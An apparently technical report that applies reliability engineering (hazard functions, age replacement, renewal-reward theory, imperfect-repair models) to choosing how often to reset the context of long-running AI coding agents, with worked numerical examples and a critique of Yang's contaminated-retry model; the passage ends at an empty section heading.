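# Periodic context resets and the long-run reliability of AI agents

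## What a context reset does, and why it resembles renewing a machine

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to run commands, edit files or search the web, and picks each next step from the results. The model retains nothing between calls. On every call it receives a text, the context, which holds its instructions and the record of the work so far. Agents that work for hours or weeks outgrow the context's maximum size, called the context window. One remedy is a context reset, in which the operator ends the session and starts a new one that has only what somebody wrote down for it. Operators also reset an agent because its chance of going wrong may climb the longer it works. Reliability engineers have long had mathematical models of equipment that ages in this way, and these models apply to agents if a reset lowers an agent's chance of failure as a new part lowers a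 machine's.

### How an agent fills its context

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. For a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. Each prompt therefore contains the previous one plus whatever the last step added. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the context window, which holds both the model's input and its output.

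*How the agent loop works*, from the documentation of Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example of a user who asks for a fix to some failing tests. In the first turn, the model runs the test suite, and three tests fail. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which pass. In the fourth, it reports the fix. Everything from the first three turns is still in the context when the fourth begins.

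Suppose an agent maintains a code repository for a week and makes a dozen such repairs a day. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative sizes for a similar repair in tokens, the words or pieces of words that models process. About 7,900 tokens load before the user types anything. The request takes 45, and reading four source files takes 6,900. With search results, edits, test output and the model's own explanations included, the repair adds roughly 11,800. At that rate, fourteen or fifteen repairs fill 90% of a 200,000-token window, which happens on the second day. Many of Anthropic's newer models have million-token windows, which the same agent would fill to 90% on the seventh day.

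### One agent through a compaction and a reset

Suppose the agent starts on Monday with the smaller window. In the opening message, the operator tells it, among other things, not to change the public interface of the payments module. A project instruction file on disk requires a full test run before every commit. Another rule, which covers only the database folder, loads when the agent opens a file there. That day the agent also tries to upgrade a library, finds that the new version breaks the build, and goes back to the old one.

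On Tuesday the context nears its limit and the software compacts it, replacing the earlier part with a summary and continuing the same session. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the system prompt stays the same, and the project instruction file and the agent's own memory notes reload from disk. The rule for the database folder is absent from the context until the agent next opens a file there. A structured summary replaces the conversation. According to Anthropic, it covers the user's requests, the files the agent examined or changed, errors and their fixes, pending tasks and current work. Full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning are lost. In Anthropic's sample session, the context falls from about 22,200 tokens to about 9,100, and the summary is roughly an eighth as long as the text it replaces. Claude Code then rereads up to five of the most recently modified files, but restores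 only the path of any file longer than 5,000 tokens.

Monday's instruction about the payments module may now be lost, because it was given only in the conversation. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a session may not survive and advises users to put lasting rules in the instruction file. The summary may mention the failed upgrade under errors, but it probably will not include the reasoning that ruled out the new version.

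Other software compacts differently. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes several methods available in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software. The options include summarizing the conversation, deleting all but the three most recent tool results, and, more crudely, discarding the oldest messages to keep 80% of the conversation. By default, every method starts when the conversation fills 90% of the context window. According to Bolin, OpenAI's own compaction service replaces the old history with an encrypted item, so an operator cannot read it to check what was kept.

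After a reset, a new session in Claude Code starts without any of the earlier conversation. It loads the system prompt, the instruction file and the start of the memory notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. The agent has to get anything else from a handoff note, which is a summary or file that the old session wrote before it ended, or by inspecting the repository. According to Anthropic, compaction preserves continuity but doesn't give the agent a clean slate. A reset does, but the handoff must contain enough state for the next agent to pick up the work. Resets also add delay, use more tokens and require a more complicated control program. Anthropic relied on resets with one of its models and dropped them for a later one.

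| What the agent had | After Tuesday's compaction | After Thursday's reset |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Stays | Loads again |
| Project instruction file | Reloads from disk | Loads from disk |
| Rule for the database folder | Absent until the agent opens a file there | Absent until the agent opens a file there |
| Operator's opening message | Survives as the summary words it | Survives if the handoff note repeats it |
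| Tool outputs and reasoning | Gone, apart from excerpts | Gone, apart from anything in the note |
| The failed library upgrade | Perhaps a line in the summary | Perhaps a line in the note |
| Code, commits, memory files | Remain on disk | Remain on disk |
| Deployments, database changes | Remain in the world | Remain in the world |

The last two rows are persistent state, which neither kind of context boundary erases. This makes a reset workable, because the new session finds the code where the old one left it, but it also preserves mistakes. Claude Code can undo its own file edits from snapshots, but Anthropic notes that these snapshots don't cover databases, deployments and other remote systems. If the agent damaged a production database on Wednesday, Thursday's session starts with the damage and may have no record of the cause.

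The full transcript is often kept too, outside the model's context. Claude Code writes each message and tool result to a local file, and Inspect retains the complete history while sending the model a shortened one. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues for keeping such a log because choosing what to discard means guessing what later steps will need, and a wrong guess can't be undone if nobody stored the original. The hosted service it describes lets the agent's software fetch past events from the log. The agent can then recover lost information in principle, but something still has to prompt it to look.

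Handoff notes need careful upkeep. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature that lets a model store files between sessions, includes a standing warning to the model that its "context window might be reset at any moment". For long software projects, Anthropic recommends that the first session set up a progress log, a checklist of features and a pointer to the startup script. Each later session should read these files first and update the log before it ends. The agent should mark a feature complete only after testing it from end to end, because if the log wrongly lists a feature as finished, the next session starts from that error and has little reason to doubt it unless it tests the feature again.

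### Hazard, survival and renewal

*Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the statistics handbook from the US standards institute NIST, leaves the definition of failure to the engineer and the customer. In this report, an agent's failure is an event after which its run cannot continue acceptably without outside help, except where a study defines it otherwise.

Write T for the run age at which an agent fails, where run age is the time it has worked since its last reset. The survival function S(t) is the probability that T is greater than t, in other words that the agent gets past age t without failing. The hazard rate h(t) is the rate of failure at age t among the agents that have lasted that long. If f(t) is the probability density of T and F(t) = 1 − S(t) is the probability of failure by age t, then

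h(t) = f(t) / [1 − F(t)] = f(t) / S(t).

NIST compares the hazard rate to a speedometer reading: it gives the rate at this instant, the next instant may differ, and units that have already failed no longer count. Adding up the hazard from 0 to t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and IEEE's *Hazard Function*, a reference page from the engineers' professional body, gives the link back to survival:

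S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

Engineers often use a Weibull distribution, for which H(t) = (t/η)^β. The scale η sets how long units typically last, and the shape β sets how they age. The hazard is constant if β = 1, rises with age if β is above 1, and falls with age if β is below 1. In NIST's worked example, a car's fuel pump has β = 1.5 and η = 8,000 hours. If it runs 800 hours a year, it has a 30% chance of failing within five years. By the same formula, fitting a new pump every year would reduce the chance of any failure over the five years to about 15%. The total running time would be the same, but each pump would be replaced before its hazard rose further.

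An example with invented numbers shows the same effect more sharply. One agent has a constant hazard of 0.01 per hour. The other has a hazard that starts at zero and rises linearly, h(t) = 0.01 × t/12, reaching 0.01 per hour at twelve hours and 0.02 at twenty-four. The table gives the probability that each agent has not yet failed.

| Hours worked | Constant hazard | Rising hazard, no resets | Rising hazard, reset every 24 h | Rising hazard, reset every 12 h |
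|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 79% | 79% | 79% | 89% |
| 48 | 62% | 38% | 62% | 79% |
| 168 | 19% | under 0.001% | 19% | 43% |

A one-day test could not distinguish the first two agents by their survival rates. Over a week, one has roughly a one-in-five chance of surviving and the other has practically none. The last two columns assume that every reset has no drawbacks and returns the hazard to zero. Resetting the agent with the constant hazard would change nothing, because its chance of surviving the next hour is the same at any age.

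Those two columns describe a renewal process, a sequence of independent lives X₁, X₂, X₃, … that all have the same probability distribution. Each life begins as good as new. With planned resets at run age τ, the reset interval, a life ends when the agent fails or reaches age τ, whichever comes first. The chance of getting through n full intervals without a failure is then S(τ)ⁿ.

NIST uses the term hazard rate only for the first failure of units that nobody repairs. For repaired systems that return to service, it uses a separate measure, the rate of occurrence of failures, because a repaired system may not behave like a new one. Using the term hazard rate for an agent after its fifth reset therefore assumes that the next session is a new unit, independent of the earlier ones. Compaction looks more like a repair, since the same session continues with part of its history intact and its run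 age keeps increasing.

### The proposal and what it assumes

The proposal is to reset agents on a schedule. If the hazard rises with run age and a reset returns it to its starting value, no session runs at a hazard above h(τ), and the average risk per hour settles at H(τ)/τ however long the job lasts. In the example above, that average is 0.01 per hour with daily resets and 0.005 with resets every twelve hours. Resets limit the risk per hour and delay failure, but some failure remains almost certain over a long enough job.

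Scheduled replacement helps only when the hazard rises with age. Many machines follow a bathtub curve, which IEEE's *Failure Rate* divides into an early period when defective units fail quickly, a long middle period with a roughly constant failure rate, and a final period of wear. Scheduled replacement helps in the final period and gains nothing in the middle one. In the early period it does harm, because it replaces a proven unit with an untested one. Agents could plausibly have an early period too, since a new session may be most error-prone while it works out the state of the project from a note and a folder of files.

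The reset also has to be complete. Arguably it comes closer to this than most repairs do. The model does not wear, because its parameters do not change during a run, and a reset discards the accumulated context. But the code, the database and the handoff note have also been building up, and the reset leaves them in place. If the faults that matter are there, the new session starts partway up the hazard curve, which engineers would call an imperfect repair.

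Finally, writing and reading the handoff note has to take little time and few tokens, and the break itself must rarely cause a failure. Boundary loss is the probability p that the break does cause one, for instance because the note left out the instruction about the payments module. Resetting every twelve hours for a week means thirteen breaks. If each had a 5% chance of causing a failure, the 43% in the table would drop to about 22%, barely better than the 19% that daily resets achieve when breaks cause no failures. The best interval therefore depends on p as much as on how steeply the hazard climbs.

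## Theory: the best reset interval when risk rises with run age

Resetting an agent at a fixed run age, or on failure if that comes sooner, is what reliability engineers call age replacement. In *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies*, Barlow and Hunter (1960) used renewal theory to find the schedules that keep equipment working for the largest fraction of the time. The formulas assume that each reset is complete, and several of the answers change when resets are incomplete.

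Take an agent whose time to failure follows a Weibull distribution with shape 2 and scale 100 hours. The figures are invented, but they make the formulas easy to check:

H(t) = (t/100)², S(t) = exp[−(t/100)²], h(t) = t/5,000 per hour.

The hazard is 0.002 per hour after ten hours of work and 0.02 after a hundred. Without resets, the agent lasts 89 hours on average.

### Survival over many resets

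The probability S(τ)ⁿ of getting through n full sessions extends to a run that stops partway through the next one. If the resets themselves cause no failures and u is less than τ,

P(no failure by nτ + u) = S(τ)ⁿ × S(u).

*Entropy of Sharp Restart* (2022) derives the matching probability density, S(τ)ⁿ f(u). Sharp restart means restarting an unfinished task at fixed intervals until it is complete. In that literature, the random time is how long the task takes to complete, so restarts that lengthen it are harmful. Such restarts are helpful here because the random time is how long an agent runs before it fails.

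With free resets every ten hours, the example agent has a 99.0% chance of getting through each session. Its chance of reaching 100 hours is 90%, compared with 37% without resets. Its chance of reaching 1,000 hours is 37%, while an agent without resets has practically no chance. By 5,000 hours the chance is down to 0.7%, and it tends to zero as the run goes on.

With ten-hour resets, the average risk per hour, H(τ)/τ, is 0.001. For this agent, that risk is proportional to the reset interval, so halving the interval halves the risk. A 99% chance of running for a whole year without a failure would require a reset every 41 seconds, assuming resets work perfectly and have no overhead.

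### Mean time to failure with boundary loss

Let W(τ) be the average number of hours that a session works before it ends, either in failure or at the planned reset. The chance that a session is still running at age t is S(t) for any t below τ, and zero afterwards. The mean of a positive quantity is the area under its survival function, so

W(τ) = ∫₀^τ S(t) dt.

Now let M(τ) be the mean working time until the first failure, counting all sessions. The agent works W(τ) hours in its first session, on average. It reaches the planned reset with probability S(τ), and gets across the boundary without a failure with probability 1 − p, where p is the boundary loss. If it does, it faces the same prospects as at the start, and can expect another M(τ) hours. Hence

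M(τ) = W(τ) + (1 − p) S(τ) M(τ),

which rearranges to

M(τ) = W(τ) / [1 − (1 − p) S(τ)].

In *Mean-performance of sharp restart I*, Eliazar and Reuveni (2020) derive the version with p = 0 by the same argument and cite Barlow and Proschan's *Mathematical Theory of Reliability* for the formula. They note that restarting and preventive maintenance have the same mathematical setting but different goals.

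The denominator is the probability that a session ends in failure, either at the boundary or before it. With ten-hour sessions and p = 1%, the example agent works an average of 9.97 hours per session, and 1.99% of sessions end in failure. On average, it works for about 50 sessions, or 502 hours, before the first failure. The table gives the mean life in working hours for other intervals.

| Reset interval | No boundary loss | p = 1% | p = 5% |
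|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10,000 | 99 | 20 |
| 5 hours | 2,001 | 401 | 95 |
| 10 hours | 1,002 | 502 | 168 |
| 20 hours | 503 | 404 | 226 |
| 50 hours | 209 | 201 | 177 |
| 100 hours | 118 | 117 | 115 |
| Never | 89 | 89 | 89 |

If resets cause no failures, shorter intervals are always better for this agent. If each reset has a 1% chance of causing a failure (p = 1%), very short intervals become worse than somewhat longer ones. With resets every ten hours, that 1% halves the mean life, because each reset is as likely to cause a failure as the ten hours of work before it. With hourly resets, nearly all failures come from the resets. At p = 5%, an agent reset every hour lasts 20 hours on average, compared with 89 hours if it is never reset.

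Even so, some reset interval is always better than never resetting in this example, because the hazard rises without limit and continuing eventually becomes riskier than any reset that sometimes works. With a boundary loss of 50%, the best interval is 109 hours, but it barely raises the mean life, from 89 hours to 92.

### A formula for the best interval

Working with survival over a long run gives a simple expression for the best interval. The probability of getting through n sessions and n boundaries is

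[(1 − p) S(τ)]ⁿ = exp{−n [H(τ) + q]}, where q = −ln(1 − p).

The quantity q puts the boundary loss on the same scale as the cumulative hazard. It is close to p when p is small: for a loss of 1%, q is 0.01005. Since n sessions take nτ hours, the average risk per hour is

r(τ) = [H(τ) + q] / τ.

Lengthening the interval spreads q over more hours but lets the hazard climb further. The derivative of r(τ) is zero when

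τ h(τ) − H(τ) = q.

For a Weibull distribution with shape β and scale η, H(τ) = (τ/η)^β and τ h(τ) = β H(τ). The condition becomes (β − 1)(τ/η)^β = q, so the best interval is

τ* = η × [q / (β − 1)]^(1/β).

For the example agent with p = 1%, the formula gives a reset interval of 100 × √0.01005, or 10.0 hours. The formula gives the exact interval that maximizes the odds of surviving a very long run, but only approximates the one that maximizes mean life, which is 10.1 hours. The approximation worsens as boundary loss grows. At p = 20%, the formula gives 47 hours, but the interval that maximizes mean life is 51 hours.

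Dividing the condition by τ gives h(τ) = [H(τ) + q]/τ, so the operator should reset when the current hazard has risen to the average risk per hour of the whole policy, boundaries included. Before that age, another hour in the same session is safer than an average hour, and after it, another hour is riskier. Eliazar and Reuveni prove an exact counterpart for the mean life M(τ) under free restarts, which equals 1/h(τ) wherever its curve is level.

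Suppose the example agent has a job that takes a week, or 168 hours. Without resets, it would have a 6% chance of finishing without a failure. Sixteen resets, just under ten hours apart, would raise that to 72%, even though each reset has a 1% chance of causing a failure. With hourly resets, the chance would be only 18%.

The operator only needs an approximate interval. With shape 2, an interval half or twice the best one raises the risk per hour by a quarter, which is why the table shows about 400 hours for both the five-hour and twenty-hour intervals. The formula contains a square root in this case, so misestimating a small boundary loss by a factor of four changes the calculated interval by a factor of two.

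The shape of the hazard affects the size of the gain more than it affects the best reset interval. In the next figures, the scale stays at 100 hours and the boundary loss at 1%.

| Shape β | Best interval | Mean life at that interval | Mean life without resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 12 hours | 113 hours | 96 hours |
| 1.5 | 7 hours | 247 hours | 90 hours |
| 2 | 10 hours | 502 hours | 89 hours |
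| 3 | 17 hours | 1,143 hours | 89 hours |

Without resets, the four agents have nearly the same mean life, and resetting each of them about every ten hours would be reasonable. But the first agent gains less than a fifth from resets, while the last gains more than tenfold. An operator who knows only an agent's mean life cannot tell how much resets would help.

Agents probably also face some risks that don't depend on run age, such as an outage in an outside service. A constant hazard c adds cτ to both τ h(τ) and H(τ), so it cancels out of the condition and doesn't change the best interval, but it does reduce the benefit of resetting. If the example agent has an extra constant hazard of 0.005 per hour, ten-hour resets with p = 1% roughly double its mean life, from 68 hours to 144. Without that extra hazard, the same resets increase its mean life more than fivefold.

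Choosing the interval at random has no advantage over using the best fixed interval. Eliazar and Reuveni report that the best fixed timer does at least as well as any random one at shortening the mean time to an event, and the same holds for lengthening it. With a random timer, the mean life is the average of W(τ) divided by the average of 1 − (1 − p) S(τ). This ratio is a weighted average of M(τ) over the individual intervals, so it can't exceed the largest M(τ). The argument covers only timers. An operator who resets the agent at signs of trouble uses information that a timer doesn't, and may do better.

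### Availability and the renewal-reward theorem

Mean life doesn't include the hours the agent spends out of service. Let a planned reset take d hours, for writing and reading the handoff note, and let recovery from a failure take R hours, for finding the fault, undoing the damage and starting again. Availability is the long-run fraction of time the agent is working properly, and calculating it requires the renewal-reward theorem.

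The theorem concerns a process that repeats in independent, statistically identical cycles. Cycle i has length Xᵢ and brings a reward Rᵢ, which may depend on that length. If both have finite means, the total reward per unit of time tends to E[R₁]/E[X₁], the mean reward per cycle divided by the mean cycle length. Huang proves this in *STAT253/317 Lecture 17*, from a University of Chicago statistics course, by writing the total reward per unit of time as the reward per completed cycle multiplied by the number of cycles completed per unit of time. By the law of large numbers, the first factor tends to E[R₁] and the second to 1/E[X₁].

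If the reward is the working time in each cycle, the theorem gives the availability as

E[time working] / (E[time working] + E[time out of service]).

Huang points out that the theory allows the working time and downtime within a cycle to depend on each other, as long as the pairs are independent from cycle to cycle. Agent sessions have this dependence, because a session that ends early has failed and needs a long recovery.

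A cycle consists of one session and the downtime after it. The session ends in a successful planned reset with probability (1 − p) S(τ), which costs d hours, and otherwise in a failure, which costs R. The mean downtime per cycle is

D(τ) = d (1 − p) S(τ) + R [1 − (1 − p) S(τ)],

and the availability is

A(τ) = W(τ) / [W(τ) + D(τ)].

Suppose the example agent needs 0.1 hours for a planned reset and 10 hours for a recovery. With no resets, its availability is 88.6/98.6, or 90%. With resets every ten hours and no boundary loss, it works 9.97 hours per cycle and loses 0.20 hours, split almost evenly between resets and recoveries, so its availability is 98%. Over 1,000 clock hours, downtime falls from 101 hours to 20. Hourly resets would lower availability to 91%, because the agent would spend one hour in eleven being reset. If each reset on the ten-hour schedule also has a 1% chance of causing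 a failure, availability is 97%.

The best interval minimizes the ratio of downtime to working time, D(τ)/W(τ). Its derivative is zero when D′(τ) W(τ) = D(τ) W′(τ). Here W′(τ) = S(τ) and D′(τ) = (R − d)(1 − p) h(τ) S(τ). Substituting these and dividing by S(τ) gives the optimality condition

h(τ) W(τ) + S(τ) = R / [(R − d)(1 − p)].

The left side of the condition approaches 1 as the interval shrinks to zero. Its derivative is h′(τ) W(τ), because the other two terms cancel, so it increases with τ if the hazard rises. The right side is a fixed number above 1, so at most one interval satisfies the condition, and if one does, it is the best interval. In the Weibull example there is always such an interval, because the left side grows without limit. Barlow and Hunter also obtained their optimum as the unique solution of an integral equation.

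For the example agent without boundary loss, the right side is 10/9.9 and the best interval is 10.1 hours. This matches the best interval for mean life with a 1% boundary loss, because maximizing M(τ) leads to the same condition with 1/(1 − p) on the right, and R/(R − d) equals 1/(1 − d/R). A planned reset that takes 1% as long as a recovery therefore lengthens the best interval exactly as much as a 1% chance that the reset causes a failure. When the example agent has both, the best interval lengthens to 14 hours.

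The same calculation works for losses other than time. In Huang's example, a driver buys a new car for C₁ whenever the old one breaks down or reaches age T, and a breakdown costs a further C₂. If F(T) is the probability of a breakdown by age T, the long-run cost per unit of time is [C₁ + C₂ F(T)] / W(T). The agent's ratio D(τ)/W(τ) has this form when p = 0, with C₁ = d and C₂ = R − d. Barlow and Hunter showed in general that, with suitable substitutions, the schedule that maximizes uptime also minimizes cost. An operator who cares more about a damaged database than about idle hours can therefore put a price on each failure and each reset and solve for the interval in the same way.

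### Constant and falling hazards

If the hazard does not rise, no reset interval helps. The proof starts from the mean life under free resets. The probability of failure by age τ is F(τ) = ∫₀^τ h(t) S(t) dt, so

1/M(τ) = F(τ)/W(τ) = ∫₀^τ h(t) S(t) dt / ∫₀^τ S(t) dt.

The right side is the average hazard between ages 0 and τ, with each age weighted by the chance that the agent reaches it. Without resets, the average covers all ages, and its reciprocal is the agent's mean lifetime.

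Under a constant hazard, the average hazard is the same over any range of ages, so free resets leave the mean life unchanged at any interval. Eliazar and Reuveni prove that only a constant hazard has this property. Any boundary loss enlarges the denominator of M(τ) and shortens the mean life, so the best policy is never to reset. The left side of the optimality condition for availability stays at 1, which is below the right side whenever resets take time or sometimes fail.

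When the hazard falls with run age, its average over the early ages is higher than its average over all ages, so every free reset schedule shortens the mean life. Resets also lower the chance of surviving any period longer than one interval, because each one replaces hours at a reduced hazard with hours at the high initial hazard, which increases the total accumulated hazard. When the hazard rises with run age, both effects reverse, so free resets lengthen the mean life and raise the chance of surviving any period longer than one interval.

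We can compare the example agent with two others that last 89 hours on average when left alone, one with a constant hazard and one with a falling hazard (Weibull shape 0.5). The operator resets each agent every ten hours, without boundary loss and with the same downtimes as before.

| Hazard | Mean life, never reset | Mean life, reset every 10 h | Availability, never reset | Availability, reset every 10 h |
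|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising (shape 2) | 89 hours | 1,002 hours | 90% | 98% |
| Constant | 89 hours | 89 hours | 90% | 89% |
| Falling (shape 0.5) | 89 hours | 19 hours | 90% | 66% |

A log of failure times gives a first indication of which case applies. Eliazar and Reuveni compare the standard deviation of a random time with its mean. For failure times, if the standard deviation is smaller than the mean, at least one reset interval lengthens the mean life when resets cause no boundary loss. If it is larger, at least one interval shortens it. The example agent has a standard deviation of 46 hours and a mean of 89, so it passes. The test ignores boundary loss and doesn't identify the interval, so passing it is only a reason to look more closely.

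Some hazards fall before they rise, as in the bathtub curve. Denardo and Fox (1966), in *Nonoptimality of Planned Replacement in Intervals of Decreasing Failure Rate*, proved that the best planned replacement age is never one at which the failure rate is decreasing. Their proof covers both average cost per unit of time and total discounted cost. For availability, the optimality condition shows why. Its left side falls while the hazard falls, so an interval at which the two sides are equal gives a local minimum of availability.

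Suppose an agent's hazard is 0.02 per hour for its first ten hours, 0.001 for the next hundred, and 0.1 after that. Suppose also that resets cause no failures.

| Reset interval | Mean life | Chance of reaching 100 hours | Chance of reaching 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 94 hours | 75% | 0.009% |
| 10 hours | 50 hours | 14% | 1.8% |
| 110 hours | 336 hours | 75% | 56% |

Resetting every ten hours keeps the agent permanently in its fragile period. Waiting until 110 hours, just before the hazard jumps, gives the longest mean life of any interval. Compared with never resetting, the ten-hour schedule nearly halves the mean life but makes the agent 200 times as likely to reach 200 hours. *Tail-behavior roadmap for sharp restart* (2020) shows that, in general, restarts at fixed intervals can move the mean and the chance of an extremely long duration in opposite directions. For a job of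 known length, the operator should therefore choose the interval by the probability of surviving that length, since the agent may be less likely to finish under the schedule with the longer mean life.

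## Theory: when a reset does not make the agent as good as new

The formulas so far assume that an agent will last as long after a reset, on average, as a new one. But a reset doesn't clear persistent state, so any faults in it, such as a false belief in a memory file, carry over to the next session. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that keep extending their own earlier code, cites an experiment by Deng and colleagues that chained agent code across 98 milestones and saw the pass rate fall from 80% to 38%. Later milestones may simply have been harder, but bad code also makes work harder, even for a fresh session.

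The simplest way to separate the two parts is to add their hazards. Let u be the run age since the last reset and t the total working time since the project began. Then

h(u, t) = h_c(u) + h_p(t),

where h_c comes from the context and h_p from the persistent state. If the resets themselves cause no failures, the chance of getting through n sessions of length τ is

exp{−[n H_c(τ) + H_p(nτ)]}.

Resets limit the hazard from context but not the hazard from persistent state. The example agent in the previous section has a context hazard of u/5,000 per hour. If its persistent state adds a hazard that grows one tenth as fast, t/50,000, the added hazard reduces the chance of survival over a week of work by a quarter. Over 1,000 hours, it reduces that chance to less than 1/20,000 of what it would otherwise be, however often the operator resets the agent. At 500 hours, even a newly reset agent has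 a hazard of 0.01 per hour, which the context alone would reach only after 50 hours without a reset.

The persistent part can improve. An agent that writes tests and corrects its notes may leave the project safer than it found it, which lowers h_p. Reliability theory has two classical models for the worse case, in which a repair leaves some of the wear in place.

### Repairs that sometimes work completely

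*Imperfect repair* (Brown and Proschan, 1983) considers a device that is repaired whenever it fails. With a fixed probability g, the repair makes the device as good as new. Otherwise the device works again but is as old as when it failed. For an agent, this would mean that at each restart the persistent state is either sound or so damaged that clearing the context makes no difference.

Between complete repairs, the device keeps aging and fails at rate h(t). A fraction g of those failures lead to a complete repair, so complete repairs arrive at rate g × h(t). The chance of going a time t without one is therefore S(t)^g. *New results for the Brown-Proschan model of imperfect repair* (1987) proves this in another way. Brown and Proschan show that if the hazard of a new device rises with age, the hazard for the time between complete repairs rises too.

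Suppose the example agent restarts only after failures, and a quarter of the restarts are complete. The average time between complete restarts is 177 hours. An average of four failures occur in that time, so the average time between failures is 44 hours. If every restart were complete, it would be 89 hours.

The same assumption can be applied to planned resets. With resets every ten hours and no boundary loss, the mean life falls from 1,002 hours to 676 if only 80% of the resets are complete, and to 358 if half are. The drop is this large because incomplete resets can occur in a row. After two consecutive incomplete resets, an agent works through its third session at the hazard of an agent 20 to 30 hours old.

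### Virtual age

In most projects a reset probably removes some of the damage every time, rather than all or none of it. Kijima (1989), in *Some results for repairable systems with general repair*, described this with a virtual age, the age of a never-repaired machine that would have the same prospects. A machine with virtual age y survives another x hours with probability S(y + x)/S(y). Let Xₙ be the working time before the nth repair and Aₙ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the age remains afterwards. Kijima gave two rules for the virtual age Vₙ after the repair:

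Model I: Vₙ = Vₙ₋₁ + Aₙ Xₙ

Model II: Vₙ = Aₙ (Vₙ₋₁ + Xₙ)

In both models, Aₙ = 0 is a perfect repair and Aₙ = 1 leaves the age unchanged. ReliaSoft's *System Analysis Reference* explains that a repair in Model I can fix only the damage from the last period of operation. In Model II, a repair also reduces older damage.

Suppose the operator resets the example agent every ten hours and A is always 0.2. Under Model I, the virtual age after each reset is two hours higher than after the previous one. After 50 resets, the agent starts its next session with a virtual age of 100 hours and a hazard of 0.02 per hour. Under Model II, the virtual age after a reset rises from 2 hours to 2.4, then 2.48, and settles at 2.5. The average hazard settles at 0.0015 per hour, compared with 0.001 for complete resets.

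| Ten-hour resets | Chance of reaching 100 h | Chance of reaching 200 h | Chance of reaching 1,000 h | Mean life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90% | 82% | 37% | 1,002 hours |
| Model II, A = 0.2 | 87% | 75% | 22% | 672 hours |
| Model I, A = 0.2 | 76% | 38% | under 0.001% | 180 hours |
| No resets | 37% | 1.8% | under 0.001% | 89 hours |

Whether the hazard keeps climbing from session to session therefore depends on whether later sessions repair old faults. An agent that runs the full test suite at the start of each session and fixes what it finds is closer to Model II, while one that builds on whatever code is there is closer to Model I. More frequent resets help the latter only slightly, since even continual resets with no overhead would raise its mean life only to 198 hours.

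Incomplete resets reduce the benefit of resetting more than they change the best interval between resets. With a 1% boundary loss, the interval that gives the best chance of surviving a long job is 10.0 hours if resets are complete, 11.2 hours under Model I and 8.2 hours under Model II. An operator who wrongly assumes complete resets would therefore choose a reasonable interval but badly overestimate its benefit.

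### Yang's model of contaminated retries

Both classical models treat the context as fully replaceable. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, studied the opposite arrangement, in which an agent fails at a task and tries again with the failed attempt still in its context. The task is a chain of T tool calls, and an attempt succeeds only if every call does. On the first attempt, each call fails with probability ε₀. After a failed attempt the context is contaminated, and each call fails with a higher probability ε₁. The chances that an attempt succeeds are

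s₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T for the first attempt and s₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T for every later one.

The agent fails K times in a row only if it fails the first attempt and then K − 1 contaminated ones. Hence

P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1 − s₀)(1 − s₁)^(K−1).

If the operator clears the context before each retry, and the attempts are independent, every attempt succeeds with probability s₀. The chance of success within K attempts is then 1 − (1 − s₀)^K. Subtracting the contaminated version gives

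(1 − s₀)[(1 − s₁)^(K−1) − (1 − s₀)^(K−1)],

which is positive for two or more attempts because s₁ is smaller than s₀. Clean retries therefore win. Yang's printed proof has the inequality between the two success rates backwards, but the theorem is correct under the model's assumptions.

Yang applied the formula to results from Verdent, a coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Verdent solved 76.1% of them on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. Setting s₀ to 0.761 and solving for s₁ gives 0.113, so a retry would have about an 11% chance of success, compared with 76% for the first attempt. Assuming eight calls per task, Yang puts the failure rate per call at 3.4% before contamination and 23.9% after it, about 7.1 times as high. On these figures, an agent would need 28 attempts to reach a 99% chance of success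 if its retries were contaminated, and four if they were clean.

Yang reports that the model fits with an error below 0.001, but a close fit was almost guaranteed because Yang chose the value of the free parameter s₁ to reproduce the 81.2%. Testing the model would require predicting a figure not used in the fit, such as the success rate within five attempts. It is also unclear whether the attempts shared a context. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* describes "up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue" and does not mention keeping failed attempts in the context.

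Yang's comparison data are more damaging. USEagent, another coding agent, started each retry afresh, yet it solved 33.2% of issues on one attempt and only 49.5% within five. If its attempts were independent, it would have solved 86.7% within five. OpenHands went from 26.8% to 44.1%, compared with a predicted 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps to differences in difficulty between tasks, which the model leaves out. But fitting the contaminated-retry formula to either agent gives an s₁ of about 0.07, which would suggest severe contamination even though there was none. Differences in difficulty could also account for Verdent's shortfall. If Verdent always solved 69.3% of the issues, never solved 17.1%, and had an even chance on each attempt at the remaining 13.6%, it would solve 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, with no contamination.

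Another of Yang's theorems concerns how to divide a fixed budget of B tool calls between the number of attempts and their length T. It recommends

T* = √(B × ln(1 − ε₁) / ln(1 − ε₀)).

The derivation minimizes (1 − ε₀)^T (1 − ε₁)^(B/T) as an approximation to the probability of failure, but the true failure probability is (1 − s₀)(1 − s₁)^(B/T−1). In the first expression, the first factor is the probability that the first attempt succeeds, and the second has no clear meaning in the model. The derivation also has a sign error. The logarithm of the first expression has second derivative 2B ln(1 − ε₁)/T³, which is negative, so T* maximizes the expression.

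Yang reports simulations that agree with T*, but the paper's own success formula contradicts it. With the fitted error rates and a budget of 100 calls, the theorem gives an optimal attempt length of 28 calls. The formula gives a 38% chance of success at that length, 84% at ten calls and over 99.9% at five. The chance of success always falls as T grows, because longer attempts are more likely to fail and fewer of them fit in the budget. In practice, the operator cannot choose T freely because the task determines how many calls are needed.

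### Differences between tasks and runs

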